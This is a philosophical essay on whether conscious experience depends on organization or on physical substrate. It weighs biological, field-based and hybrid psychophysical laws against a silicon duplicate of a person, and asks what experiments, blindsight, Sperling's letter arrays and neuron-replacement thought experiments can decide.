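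Nervous systems combine signals between particular cells with large-scale electrical rhythms that affect many cells at once, and he conjectures that this combination is central to experience. Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies normally prefer larger objects, and activity in their brains followed the large object's flicker more closely. The experimenters then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains while showing them the small object. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster brain rhythm, at about 20 to 30 cycles per second, became synchronized with its flicker.

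This shows that the rhythm varies with what the fly attends to, which satisfies part of the test about variation. It does not show that the fly has experiences, or that the rhythm would matter if it had no effect on attention. Godfrey-Smith does not need that stronger claim. He thinks an artificial system might not have to be alive, or made of the same materials as a fly, to have experiences if its hardware worked similarly enough.

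Seth's view has functional and material elements. One functional element is his idea that the brain predicts the body's internal state, such as its heart rate and blood sugar, to keep it within safe limits, and that feelings are how these predictions appear to the organism. But according to Chandaria and colleagues, Seth distinguishes a weak biological naturalism, on which the substrate is needed only to realize the relevant functions, from a stronger version that he also develops.

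Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in artificial systems and build hardware that works continuously rather than in discrete steps. A biological naturalist must then either count such machines as alive or keep moving on to properties that engineers have not yet copied. Kleiner instead defines biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description covers every organism that can feel pain. Engineers can't undermine this version by copying more properties, but it gives up the comparison with physics, because a law about charge or current is a formal description of everything it covers.

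*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues more modestly that biological naturalism can guide research if it is understood as the claim that living systems process information in special ways, because scientists can then look for those ways. On this reading, biological naturalism need not conflict with the view that the right computations suffice for consciousness.

Block's recent position comes closest to the material view. Chandaria and colleagues discuss his 2025 "meat hypothesis", that consciousness depends on both a functional role and the biological mechanism that realizes it. He suggests that the alternation of electrical and chemical signals in our nervous systems may be what matters. The particular ions do not matter, so even this hypothesis concerns a kind of process rather than specific materials.

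Block supports the suggestion with evidence from comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest. At one stage of life, at least one species of comb jelly has an electrical nervous system, with chemical connections only where it meets the environment. Nervous systems of this kind have not led to strong candidates for consciousness, whereas the electrochemical nervous systems of other animals have.

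The comparison involves very few independent cases, and comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways. Godfrey-Smith offers a functional explanation of the pattern. Chemical connections are a good way for a nervous system to learn, so a purely electrical system would be fast but might not easily rewire itself through experience. Complex brains of any kind may therefore have needed chemical signals to evolve. If so, we would expect the pattern whether or not the chemistry matters to experience in its own right.

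Schwitzgebel raises another problem for views on which the material matters. The universe is so large that sophisticated organisms have plausibly evolved elsewhere in many different substrates, and he thinks it would be an unlikely coincidence if only those with our biology were conscious. This argument works well against laws that mention human neurons, but it has less force against a law about a basic quantity, which would apply in the same way everywhere, as gravitation does.

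He also points out that if consciousness depends on a creature's material as well as on everything it can do, consciousness loses the psychological role we would expect it to have. Two creatures could learn, talk and plan equally well although only one was conscious. A defender of law Q has to accept this consequence.

### How far the comparison goes

Mass and charge are among the most natural properties we know of, whereas "neuron" covers cells with many shapes and chemistries. Saad's post on Seth uses this contrast against biological naturalism. The difficulty of explaining experience physically gives people a reason to accept dualism, and dualists should expect the basic psychophysical laws to be elegant. Laws about biology would have to include messy details, so the problem that makes dualism attractive also counts against tying experience to life.

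The argument works against law B as a basic law, but it does not favour law O as one, because Schaffer's demand for naturalness also rules out complex organization. A supporter of B can also say that it follows from something deeper, as Chalmers says of O. The comparison with physics therefore favours laws about microphysical quantities over laws about biology.

But every basic quantity that physicists have discovered in neurons also occurs in chips. A brain with a mass of 1.4 kilograms contains roughly 4.6 × 10²⁶ electrons, and the same mass of silicon contains about 4.2 × 10²⁶. Strong electric fields also occur in both. Chandaria and colleagues report the biologist Nick Lane's proposal that feeling originates in the voltage across cell membranes, which is about 150 millivolts over 5 nanometres, or 30 million volts per metre. The insulating layers of ordinary transistors contain fields at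 least as strong. For law Q to imply that the woman has E and her silicon duplicate does not, it must depend on how a quantity is arranged or how it moves.

This need not make the law complicated, as magnetism shows. The shutters contain vast numbers of charged particles, as the wire does, but only in the wire do the charges flow. Physicists can explain the difference with a rule that covers every current. A short piece of wire of length dl contributes

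dB = (μ₀/4π) × I dl sin θ / r²

to the field at a point, where r is the distance to the point and θ is the angle between the wire and the line to it. Adding the contributions along a long straight wire gives μ₀I/(2πr), the formula used above. The rule contains no clause about switches, bulbs or copper.

A defender of law Q likewise has to say what each small part of the brain's field or current contributes to experience, and how these contributions combine into a whole person's experience. McFadden's proposal relies on a kind of pattern, integrated information in the overall field, which is already a complicated, higher-level condition. It is also unclear whether experiences add up as magnetic fields do.

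If each part contributes something, experience is extremely widespread. A law that gave every charged particle some experience would give some to rocks, and also to chips. Chalmers cannot treat this as a decisive objection, because in the 1997 exchange he describes himself as agnostic about panpsychism and says there is no knockdown argument against it. It is a bigger problem for Searle, who thinks that rocks, thermostats and electrons are not even candidates for consciousness, so he can hardly base his own view on a quantity that they all have.

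A defender of law Q might avoid this result by adding a threshold, so that amounts of Q below a certain level come with no experience. Coulomb's law has no threshold, since a single electron repels another. Thresholds are common at higher levels, as when water boils at a certain temperature, but physicists expect these to follow from laws without thresholds. A threshold in the basic psychophysical law would need the same kind of defence as an exception for gold.

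Charge was also needed to explain observations, and no X-factor has been. Suppose two light foil balls hang side by side on threads. If someone touches both with a charged rod, they swing apart. Their shape, weight and construction have hardly changed, so physicists needed a further quantity to explain the movement. Chalmers can say that the study of consciousness has no similar case. Nobody has found two systems with the same organization and different experiences, so no observation needs Q to explain it.

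The defender's best answer is that nobody has been able to find such a pair, because no one has built a non-neural duplicate of a brain. A theorist who had seen only electrical AND circuits might likewise have concluded that the magnetic field around them depends on computing AND. The first optical AND circuit would have refuted her, because a compass could show that it lacked the field. A non-neural duplicate of a brain could not settle the question about experience in the same way, because no instrument detects the absence of experience.

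This answer explains why evidence for Q is missing, but it does not supply that evidence. A philosopher who had proposed the existence of charge before anyone had noticed an electrical effect would have had a coherent idea and no reason to believe it. Law O also lacks evidence where it extends to other materials. Familiar cases give it some support, since experience changes when sleep and anaesthesia change how neurons interact, but Q might change at the same time.

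The 40-hertz oscillations that Crick and Koch proposed are one candidate for such a quantity. The case for them rests on their link with awareness, so Chalmers sees no reason to think they would give rise to experience without awareness, and certainly no reason to expect that oscillations in a test tube would give rise to experiences like his.

The history of electricity shows that this objection has limits. People first noticed charge by rubbing amber, but charge does not depend on rubbing, so the way researchers discover a quantity need not restrict where it occurs. But people learned this because charge from other sources also produced sparks and moved light objects. The oscillations in the test tube would have no comparable effect that would let anyone recognize an experience.

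## Whether a substrate law can explain the structural match

A law that ties experience to a physical quantity has to explain which experience a person has, as well as why she has one at all. If oscillations at 40 cycles per second always gave rise to experience, that alone would not explain why a tomato looks more like an orange than like a lettuce. Substrate laws therefore have to account for the detailed match between the structure of experience and the structure of awareness, which the simplest of them cannot do.

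### One quantity and many dimensions

Suppose that the colour a woman experiences depends only on the total amount of some quantity in her visual cortex. Her colour experiences could then vary only along a single scale, but the similarities among colours do not fit on one. In the idealized colour space, red is opposite green, yellow is opposite blue, and every other pair of these four colours is closer together. The colours at the two ends of a scale are the farthest apart, so they must be opposites. If red and green are at the ends, yellow and blue lie between them. If yellow is next to red, then blue is farther from red than from yellow, although blue looks more like red than like yellow. If blue is next to red, the same problem arises for yellow. Putting yellow and blue at the ends leads to the same problem.

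The argument depends only on the order of the similarities, not on exact distances. Adding light and dark colours makes the misfit worse, because colour then has three dimensions.

A defender of law Q could use several quantities at once. The electromagnetic field at a point has six numbers, three electric and three magnetic, which would be enough for one colour. But people see many colours at the same time. If we divide the visual field into only 100 patches, each with its own colour, we need 300 numbers, before counting sounds, smells and pains. Law Q must therefore depend on a pattern of values across many places or times.

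The law must also specify which patterns count as alike. The folds in the brain's outer layer differ from person to person, and a neuron's contribution to the field depends on which way the cell points, so two people could process colour in the same way but have fields of different shapes. If experience depended on the field's shape, the structure of their experiences could differ while the structure of their awareness stayed the same. To keep the match, the law would have to classify patterns by their effects on later processing, regardless of shape, which would make it a law about organization that applies in only one medium.

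### Electromagnetic field theories

McFadden's field theory is an example of such a law. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) begins with the binding problem, which is how the brain joins information from separate regions into one experience. He argues that neurons and computer chips integrate information only over time. By the time an AND gate has set its output, its inputs may have changed, so there may be no moment when a single physical state contains everything the gate has combined. A field integrates information over space, because its value at any point combines the contributions of all the charges around it.

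McFadden estimates that one neuron's firing disturbs the field only within about 80 micrometres, a region containing at most 200 neurons. He thinks the combined field of many neurons firing in step can affect those neurons, since changes of less than a thousandth of a volt across a cell's membrane can alter its firing. McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, accepts that nobody knows the exact threshold but argues that it must exceed random thermal fluctuations, which he puts at about 13 millionths of a volt.

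Some of McFadden's evidence comes from David Leopold's laboratory, where researchers trained monkeys to pull a lever when a red dot disappeared. The firing of cells in two early visual areas, V1 and V2, was unrelated to what the monkeys perceived, but slow voltage changes in the surrounding tissue matched it. McFadden attributes these changes to neurons firing in step.

In explaining integration, he overstates how much information is available at a single point in the field. He says that trillions of bits are present at each point at once, as a television programme is available to every phone within range. But a phone recovers the programme by tracking how the field at its antenna changes over time. At any one instant it has at most six numbers, and nobody could recover trillions of separate contributions from those. The information is in a pattern spread over space or time, as the dimension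 argument requires.

McFadden separates conscious from unconscious processing by the strength of disturbances in the field, but he doesn't think that strength is enough. In an epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in step and the person loses consciousness. He thinks this is because such activity carries no information about the outside world. He says that a toaster's field is not conscious either, because it is too simple to encode complex computations and cannot convey thoughts to another conscious being. In his view, the experience of hearing middle C is what it feels like to be the disturbance that correlates with that note.

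McFadden's field therefore has to be complex, correlate with what the person perceives, and influence what she does. A defender of law O could require all of this of a nervous system without mentioning fields. Requiring a field only changes which systems qualify as conscious. McFadden predicts that no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious, however fast or complex it is. Engineers could design the woman's silicon duplicate so that its chips calculate the field's influence on each neuron and send the result by wire. The duplicate would have organization F, but on McFadden's theory it would have no experience.

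McFadden's favoured medium is the electromagnetic field, not living tissue, and a silicon machine could use it. He describes a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex developed by artificial selection, in which they kept the versions that were better at telling two musical tones apart. After 5,000 generations the chip did this efficiently. Some of its components were not wired to the inputs or outputs, yet it worked less well without them. The researchers concluded that the chip had come to use electromagnetic interactions, and McFadden thinks similar methods might lead to an artificial conscious mind.

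Other field theorists do not think the field influences behaviour. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, Susan Pockett's theory treats consciousness as a by-product associated with spatial patterns in electromagnetic fields. If the field does not influence behaviour, the structural match is harder to explain. The same neurons would produce both the field and the woman's speech, so the two would be correlated. But this would not guarantee that the field patterns for red and orange are more alike than those for red and green, as the woman's reports imply.

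### The hybrid law

A defender of law Q who has built the structure of awareness into the law can state the law in two clauses. M is the medium she favours, such as a field or living neurons.

**Law H.** A system has experience only if it realizes its awareness in M. If it does, its experience has the same structure as its awareness.

One can call H a hybrid law because the substrate determines whether there is any experience and organization determines its structure. Chalmers discusses the reverse arrangement, in which organization determines whether a system has experience and physical make-up determines which qualities the experience has.

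Law H fits everything known about human beings, because every human brain contains M on any serious proposal about what M is. It also avoids the dimension argument, because M no longer has to supply the structure. But H needs one extra condition, the presence of M. Since removing that condition leaves a complete law about awareness, it looks like the exception for gold.

But laws of this form are familiar outside the study of consciousness. When someone takes a photograph on film, the lens projects a pattern of light onto the film, and the picture gets its structure from that pattern. If the same light fell on ordinary paper, no picture would form, because the paper lacks the silver compounds that darken when film is developed. So although the light determines what the picture shows, the silver compounds are still needed to explain why there is a picture at all.

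This comparison shows that a hybrid law can be true, but law H so far lacks two kinds of support that the photographic case has. Photographers can compare film with paper, and chemists can explain the difference by deeper laws that apply to all materials.

McFadden tries to show that the medium makes a difference within a single brain. He points out that someone running over rough ground must process a lot of information without noticing it, while a stubbed toe immediately takes over her thoughts. He concludes that the strength of the field, not complexity, separates conscious from unconscious processing. The example counts against theories that rely on complexity, but not against Chalmers, because the pain in the toe is available for speech and planning while most of the adjustments of the runner's feet are not. Awareness therefore already separates the two cases correctly, without any need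 for the strength of the field.

McFadden also thinks that organizational theories imply that too many things are conscious. If consciousness required only a store that pools information and makes it widely available, he says, the bloodstream would be conscious, since it distributes hormones and nutrients, and so would the internet. This is a problem for any theory stated that loosely, but not for Law O, because neither the bloodstream nor the internet has the fine-grained organization of a human brain.

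### The duplicate's mistaken judgement

When the woman and her silicon duplicate look at the tomato, both judge "I am having an experience of red." If law H is true and the duplicate lacks M, its judgement is false. Yet the two judgements come from processes with the same organization, and the difference in material affected neither. The woman seems to be right only because she happens to be made of the material that H requires.

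It is not in general a problem if the same process produces a true judgement in one case and a false one in another. A traveller who sees a lake and a traveller who sees a mirage may reason in the same way, and the first is not right merely by luck. But the lake helps to cause the first traveller's judgement, whereas naturalistic dualists usually hold that physical events have only physical causes, so on their view the woman's experience does not cause her to say that she has it.

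Chalmers faces a version of the same problem. Chalmers (2002), *Philosophy of mind*, considers epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. He writes that on this view, the relation between consciousness and reports about it seems to be "something of a lucky coincidence." A zombie would make the same reports as the woman, but its reports would be false.

| Who judges "I am having an experience" | If law O is true of our world | If law H is true of our world |
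|---|---|---|
| The woman | Right | Right |
| Her silicon duplicate in our world | Right | Wrong |
| Her physical twin in a world without psychophysical laws | Wrong | Wrong |

Law O therefore reduces the luck involved but doesn't remove it. Given law O, every functional duplicate of the woman that could exist in our world would be right about its experiences. But if law H held, natural selection might have built creatures with her organization out of something else, since selection acts on behaviour and F determines behaviour. Those creatures would have talked about experiences they didn't have.

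How objectionable this is depends partly on whether anything without M can realize F. If nothing can, the duplicate in the second row could never exist. If some other material can, a defender of law H can still say that she need not be surprised to find herself among the conscious systems, because anyone who has an experience must have M, just as anyone who is breathing must be somewhere with air. The duplicate would say the same about itself, so she must add that she knows about her experience in some way beyond judging that she has it. She can appeal here to Chalmers's view that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences. This makes the coincidence less troubling, but law H still allows for possible speakers who are wrong about being conscious for a reason that has nothing to do with how they think.

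Physicalists who tie experience to a substrate can avoid the problem. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, imagines an identity theorist who holds that experiences are identical to certain carbon-based brain states, and that creatures with silicon-based states have only "ersatz-experiences." Such a theorist should say the difference is trivial. Our word "experience" refers to our states, theirs refers to their states, and both groups make true judgements about themselves. Pautz compares this with a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants are not mistaken about their rivers. Naturalistic dualists can't adopt this answer, because they think experience is a further feature of the world that the silicon-based creatures either have or lack.

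Chalmers sharpens the objection with a thought experiment he calls "dancing qualia" ("qualia" are the qualities of experience). If the woman sees red and her duplicate sees blue, then somewhere in the series of people with part-silicon brains between them, two must differ in no more than a tenth of their brains' make-up and yet have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could give the first of these two a silicon copy of the circuit where they differ, with a switch to change between the circuits. Flipping the switch would make her experience alternate, perhaps between red and blue, or between vivid and faint if silicon brings no experience. But her functional organization would stay the same, so she would not remark on the change or form any belief about it. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that a rational, attentive person would notice. In an exchange published in The New York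 Review of Books, Searle replied that this begs the question. "Notice" refers to a functional process, and the two sides dispute whether a change in conscious noticing must come with a change in that process. Searle is right that the argument does not refute a substrate law. But it does show that a defender of such a law must accept either a striking change that an attentive person fails to notice or a conscious noticing that makes no difference to her brain's organization.

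### Why experience fits cognition at all

The coincidence objection is about two systems under one law. A broader puzzle arises when we compare possible laws: why does experience fit what people do and say? Many different psychophysical laws are conceivable, and under most of them there would be no such fit. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett call this fit psychophysical harmony.

Pain gives a person a reason to avoid whatever is hurting her, and the brain state that accompanies pain makes her avoid it. Pautz calls this match between reasons and behaviour normative harmony and imagines laws under which it fails. Under one set of laws, oranges would taste to us as rotten flesh does now, and rotten flesh as oranges do. If physical events have only physical causes, we would still eat the oranges eagerly and say that they tasted wonderful. Under another set, every brain state would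 come with the same lukewarm sensation all over the body, and our behaviour would be as complex as it is now.

Natural selection explains why some brain state makes animals avoid injury, but it cannot explain why that state comes with pain, because selection does not influence the laws of nature.

Cutter and Crummett also describe semantic harmony, which holds when people's judgements about their experiences are true. They admit that words partly adjust to the experiences people have. Someone who had always had green experiences of tomatoes would correctly call those experiences "red". But judgements about similarity do not adjust in this way. If the laws swapped our experiences of red and orange and left the rest alone, many of our statements about which colours look most alike would be false.

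They show with two machines that a common cause in the brain explains less of the structural match than it seems to. The first machine makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD." A mechanism inside that produces both the sound and the word would explain this correlation. The second machine makes a high sound before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD." Here a shared mechanism would not explain why the words are true of the sounds. Pockett's version of the field theory, where the neurons produce both the field and the report, has the same gap.

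Even if experience influences the brain, that does not explain the match either. If sounds affected what the second machine printed, higher sounds might make it choose words later in the alphabet. Similarly, experience could influence behaviour in many ways, and only a few would make people avoid pain. McFadden can say that a disturbance in the brain's field helps to cause reports of middle C, but he still has to explain why that disturbance feels like middle C and not like a toothache.

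Changing the status of the laws does little to explain the match. Pautz argues that Schaffer's grounding principles, which replace psychophysical laws, would show the same unexplained pattern. He thinks identity theory avoids the problem because it does not posit two things that must fit together, but he rejects it for other reasons and admits that he has no good solution. Cutter and Crummett conclude that a designer probably chose the laws. They illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers. If harmony is 50 times more likely given a designer, and atheism was ten times more probable than theism beforehand, theism becomes five times more probable than atheism. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability.

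In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises the related question of why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe so that any conscious experiences occur. A law could instead tie experience to a physical pattern that never occurs. This possibility counts against substrate laws to the extent that they need a special medium, which the universe might not have contained.

### Whether simplicity predicts the match

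Chalmers assumes that the world is a simple and reasonable place, but Cutter and Crummett argue that a simple world would not be harmonious. A law that paired every physical state with the same experience of a buzzing noise would be simpler than any law that preserves the structure of awareness.

To see how simplicity bears on the match, suppose a brain can register nine hues, evenly spaced around a circle, and a law assigns one of nine experienced hues to each.

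| Kind of law | Number of such laws | Binary digits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Every registration brings the same hue | 9 | 3.2 |
| Different registrations bring different hues, and all distances match | 18 | 4.2 |
| Different registrations bring different hues, in any order | 362,880 | 18.5 |

The 18 matching laws are the nine rotations of the circle and their nine mirror images. If each extra binary digit needed to specify a law halves its initial probability, a matching law is about 20,000 times as probable as a scrambled one, which can only be stated as a list. But a law that assigns the same hue throughout is twice as probable as a matching one. This count leaves out the words needed to state each kind of rule, and including them would also favour the uniform law.

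Chalmers can reply that we should use simplicity to choose only among laws that fit the data. Any reader knows that her experience varies, so she can reject the uniform laws. Among the remaining laws, those that preserve structure are much simpler than the rest. This is a good reason to believe that our world has such a law, but it does not explain why it has one, since the uniform law was simpler and could have been true.

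The same reasoning is a problem for the most natural form of law Q. Basic physical laws deal with small-scale quantities, so Cutter and Crummett suggest that we might have expected experience to mirror the brain's microscopic structure and so be a chaotic mess. Human experience instead follows large-scale features such as the layout of a scene. To explain this, a defender of law Q has to add something about organization. The match therefore counts heavily against a law stated only in terms of a quantity.

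The structural match counts much less against law H. Organizational invariance requires only that functional duplicates have the same experiences, so it does not predict the match by itself. A world where everyone always hears the same buzz would satisfy it. To get the match, defenders of both law O and law H have to add that experience preserves the structure of awareness. Law H is still longer because it mentions M, so the dispute between them is again about whether that condition is needed.

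Preserving structure does not guarantee harmony. If the laws swapped pleasure and pain at every level of intensity, all the distances along that scale would stay the same, as they do when red and green are swapped in the idealized colour space. A stronger law would have to mention what experiences give people reason to do. Saad has proposed that, within certain limits, an experience causes whichever physical state is the most appropriate response to it. Cutter and Crummett describe a version that runs the other way, in which a brain state produces the experience whose reasons best fit the state's functional role. Because that law's condition is a functional role and does not mention material, the law as it stands would apply to the silicon duplicate as well as to the woman. A defender of law H could restrict it to M, with the same drawback as before.

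## What experiments and reports can decide

Scientists usually settle a dispute between two laws by finding a case where the laws predict different measurements. Laws O, B and Q differ on the woman's silicon duplicate, but its reports fit all three. Researchers can also record brain activity, reaction times and eye movements, and might hope that some pattern in these records would favour one law.

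### Why the data come out the same

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, argues that no data could favour one law if physics is causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, as naturalistic dualists such as Chalmers believe. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose two psychophysical laws compete, and researchers run an experiment to choose between them.
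2. The experiment produces scans, key presses or recorded speech. To analyse or share these data, the researchers have to store them on a physical device, such as a hard disk.
3. The physical state of the disk, namely the direction of magnetization in each of its tiny regions, completely determines what data it holds.
4. If physics is closed, physical laws alone determine that state.
5. So the data are the same whichever psychophysical law is true, and they cannot favour either.

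Ink on paper and sound waves in air are physical too, so handwritten notes and conversation don't avoid the problem.

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, turn the argument into a proof. Let P be all the physical events that natural science describes, and let d(P) be the data that those events leave on the storage device. A theory that respects closure may mention only some of these events, but it cannot change them. If P_O and P_B are the physical events that occur according to laws O and B, then

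d(P_O) = d(P) = d(P_B).

If physics involves chance, d(P) is a set of possible results, and the set is the same for both laws. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is an unscientific assumption, because no experiment can distinguish between theories of consciousness that accept it. They apply this conclusion to physicalist theories as well as to dualism.

Kleiner also applies the argument to communication. One person describes an experience to another through some physical channel. If physics is closed, the state of the channel does not depend on the experience, so he argues that the message cannot be about it.

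This version proves less than it seems to. A falling barometer does not depend on the coming storm, but it carries information about the storm because a drop in air pressure leads to both. Similarly, if a psychophysical law ties the woman's experience to the brain state that produces her words, someone who knows the law can infer the experience from the words. But people can use a barometer to predict storms only because they have observed both. Nobody observes the duplicate's experiences independently of its reports, so we cannot use the reports to determine which law connects the two.

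The woman knows her own experiences without a hard disk. Kleiner and Hartmann reply that she has to store or transmit what she finds by introspection before other scientists can use it. Her private knowledge still lets her reject any law that implies she has no experience, but it doesn't let her choose among O, B and Q, which all imply that she sees red.

### If experience affects physical events

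The argument fails if experience affects what happens physically. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, call something dynamically relevant to a system if the system would develop differently without it. A heavy box in the boot of a car is dynamically relevant, for example, because the car would corner differently without it. They argue that any experiment on consciousness presupposes that experience is dynamically relevant. A volunteer's button press is evidence of whether she saw a briefly flashed picture only if the press can depend on her experience.

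For example, suppose that the experience of red makes certain neurons fire slightly earlier than physics alone predicts. Engineers could build a silicon brain that follows the physical predictions for neurons and leaves out this effect. If the experience arises from organization and affects chips as it affects neurons, recordings should show the silicon brain departing from its design when it looks at a tomato. If the experience requires living neurons, recordings should show the silicon brain following its design exactly.

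An experiment could detect consciousness changing what a processor computes only if engineers let the processor deviate from its specification. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that manufacturers design and test processors to follow a specification exactly, and that error correction suppresses any deviation. They infer that if consciousness affects how a system's states change over time, AI systems running on such processors cannot be conscious, because the processors would prevent consciousness from having any effect. The inference assumes that a conscious machine's experience would change its computation. A functionalist can reply that the experience might have its effect by being part of the computation, so a chip following its specification would already show that effect.

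Chalmers cannot use this way out without giving up the claim that physics is closed. Kleiner observes that physics does not prove that it is closed, and that physicists often look for modifications of the known laws. But no experiment has shown neurons departing from physical law because of experience. If one did, engineers who copied everything neurons do would copy the departure too, and the duplicate's reports would again match the woman's.

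### Bridging principles

Researchers often draw conclusions about experience from physical data, but Chalmers says they can do so only with a bridging principle, a physical criterion for the presence of experience. The usual criterion is that a person experiences what she can report. Experimenters need a different criterion for animals. When Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall looked for the neurons behind monkeys' perception of movement, they assumed that a monkey saw an object move if it reliably responded with an eye movement or by pressing a bar. Chalmers thinks nearly all such criteria follow from one principle, that experience goes with awareness.

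He describes the search for the neural basis of experience as an inference from two premises. The first is the bridging principle that experience goes with awareness. The second comes from experiments, and is that some process, N, makes information available in a particular species. The conclusion is that N goes with experience in that species.

Chalmers's main example is the 40-hertz oscillations that Crick and Koch proposed as the basis of experience. The hypothesis was attractive because the oscillations might bind pieces of information together and place them in working memory, where other processes can use them. Neuroscientists would stop regarding the oscillations as the basis of experience if they turned out to have only minor effects on the rest of the brain. Chalmers makes the same point about Benjamin Libet's proposal that neural activity has to last about half a second to become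 conscious, since long-lasting activity may be the kind that has widespread effects.

A version of law Q might say that the oscillations themselves give rise to experience, so that a system with awareness but no oscillations has no experience. Chalmers thinks the data cannot support this version, because the evidence for the oscillations came through awareness. More generally, he says that data interpreted using a bridging principle can never support a conclusion that contradicts the principle.

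This is a good reason not to count the oscillations as evidence for law Q, but it is not evidence against Q. A method that assumes a link between awareness and experience cannot confirm that link or show that it holds in every material.

He also assumes more than human experiments require. They require only that awareness and experience go together in human beings, which supporters of O, B and Q all accept. Law Q is consistent with the data, though it conflicts with the universal principle.

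Scientists can sometimes correct the assumption they started from. People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and would not have trusted an instrument whose readings usually conflicted with touch. Yet a deep cellar feels cool in summer and warm in winter, and people now accept the thermometer's nearly constant reading because its readings fit many other effects of temperature, such as the melting of ice.

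Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, note that a report depends on memory, language and the decision to answer, as well as on the inner state it describes. They recommend checking reports against similarity judgements, confidence, error correction and bodily responses. If several of these indicated that a person had seen something she denied seeing, researchers could reasonably doubt the denial. But a functional duplicate would produce the same results on all these measures, so researchers can use them to correct a report but not to find out whether consciousness depends on what the system is made of.

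### Blindsight

Experiments have come closest to separating awareness from experience in unusual human cases. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter shows a red or green light there and makes them guess its colour, they are right far more often than chance. They appear to use visual information without any visual experience.

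Chalmers denies that blindsight is awareness without experience. The information is not directly available to these patients, who do not mention the light or act on it unless prompted, and it reaches far fewer processes than ordinary visual information does. He adds that the patients may have a faint experience, in which case one could also credit them with weak awareness. Blindsight is consistent with organizational invariance, because the patients' brains process visual information differently from other people's.

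A stronger case would be a patient who could use the information spontaneously but still had no experience. Block calls this imagined condition "superblindsight" and says there is no reason to think it occurs. According to Chalmers, Block also grants that there is reason to believe visual experience is present in the nearest real cases, a monkey and a human patient.

Researchers can study a related question under better control in healthy volunteers. When a picture is too faint or brief for a person to see consciously, her brain usually receives less information about it, and that alone could explain why she makes less use of it. Thorat and Chopra therefore review studies that control for this difference, for instance by comparing conditions in which people do equally well on a direct test but differ in whether they consciously see the stimulus. The clearest evidence is that conscious perception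 changes how people control their attention, and there is narrower evidence that it affects how they evaluate their own performance. People can still link simple features to locations, and retrieve information, without conscious perception.

These findings support Chalmers's claim that a difference in experience comes with a difference in function. But they could hardly have refuted it, because researchers use what a volunteer says or does to decide which stimuli she consciously saw. Chalmers acknowledges that blindsight and similar conditions can only refine the coherence principle, not damage it. If no possible patient could count against the principle, the patients who fit it do little to confirm it.

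### Letters that disappear

Block's best-known example of the opposite case, experience without awareness, comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. He flashed an array of letters, such as three rows of three, too briefly for people to name them all. A tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to name. Viewers could name most of the letters in that row, but could not then name the others. They didn't know beforehand which row they would have to name, so their visual systems must have briefly held information about every row.

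Block concludes that the viewers experienced all nine letters but had access to only three. Chalmers replies that information about all nine was available at first, and that using some of it destroyed the rest. Since he defines awareness as availability, not use, the viewers were aware of all nine. In another of Block's examples, someone suddenly realizes that a drill has been making noise outside for some time. Chalmers again says the information was available throughout, although the person had not been using it.

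Sperling's result fits both descriptions, and the disagreement is mostly about what should count as access. The result also leaves open whether viewers experienced nine definite letters or only an array of letter-like shapes that they could quickly inspect. Thorat and Chopra mention the second possibility, that the apparent richness of experience partly reflects information people can consult when they need it. Asking the viewers to describe the unnamed letters would not settle this, because they would have lost the information by then.

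### Paralysed patients

In The New York Review of Books, Searle offered patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome as a counterexample to the link between functional organization and consciousness. In this illness the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and severe cases can leave a person completely paralysed but still conscious. Chalmers replied that his principle concerns systems that function identically, so people who function differently are irrelevant to it. Searle answered that the physical behaviour of these patients is exactly like that of people who are totally unconscious, so by Chalmers's definition the two groups have the same functional organization.

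Searle is wrong about the definition. It covers a brain's inner workings as well as behaviour, and these patients' brains work very differently from those of people under anaesthesia. A patient who hears a doctor's question may understand it, remember it and form an answer, though her muscles do not respond. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers similarly suggests that in dreams the information reaches a position from which it could normally guide action, while the processes that would carry it out are mostly shut down.

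The example refutes the view that consciousness depends only on outward behaviour. But here too, part of the evidence comes from reports, since patients who recover can describe what they heard while they could not move. In all these cases the brain is made of living neurons, so a supporter of law B can accept Chalmers's account of them.

### Replacing neurons and asking the patient

Gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips would change its material while keeping its organization. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing one of a person's neurons with a chip that detects the same electrical and chemical signals and releases the same chemicals in response. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, let the two chips communicate electronically, and continue until no neurons are left.

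Chalmers argues that if the final brain has no experience, then experience either vanishes all at once when the surgeons replace some particular neuron or fades over the series. He imagines Joe, who is partway through the series, at a basketball game, exclaiming at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. If Joe's experience has faded, perhaps to a pale pink, then he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, even though he is rational and attentive. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience probably does not fade.

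Searle described a different outcome. As the chips spread, the patient realizes that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly saying that she sees a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in her brain could correspond to this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle does not suppose that the chips produce the belief.

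These arguments concern plausibility, but Chalmers also considers trying a version of the experiment on himself. Surgeons could install the backup silicon circuit from his "dancing qualia" argument and switch it on and off. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that organization determines experience. He grants that the result would not be a proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously.

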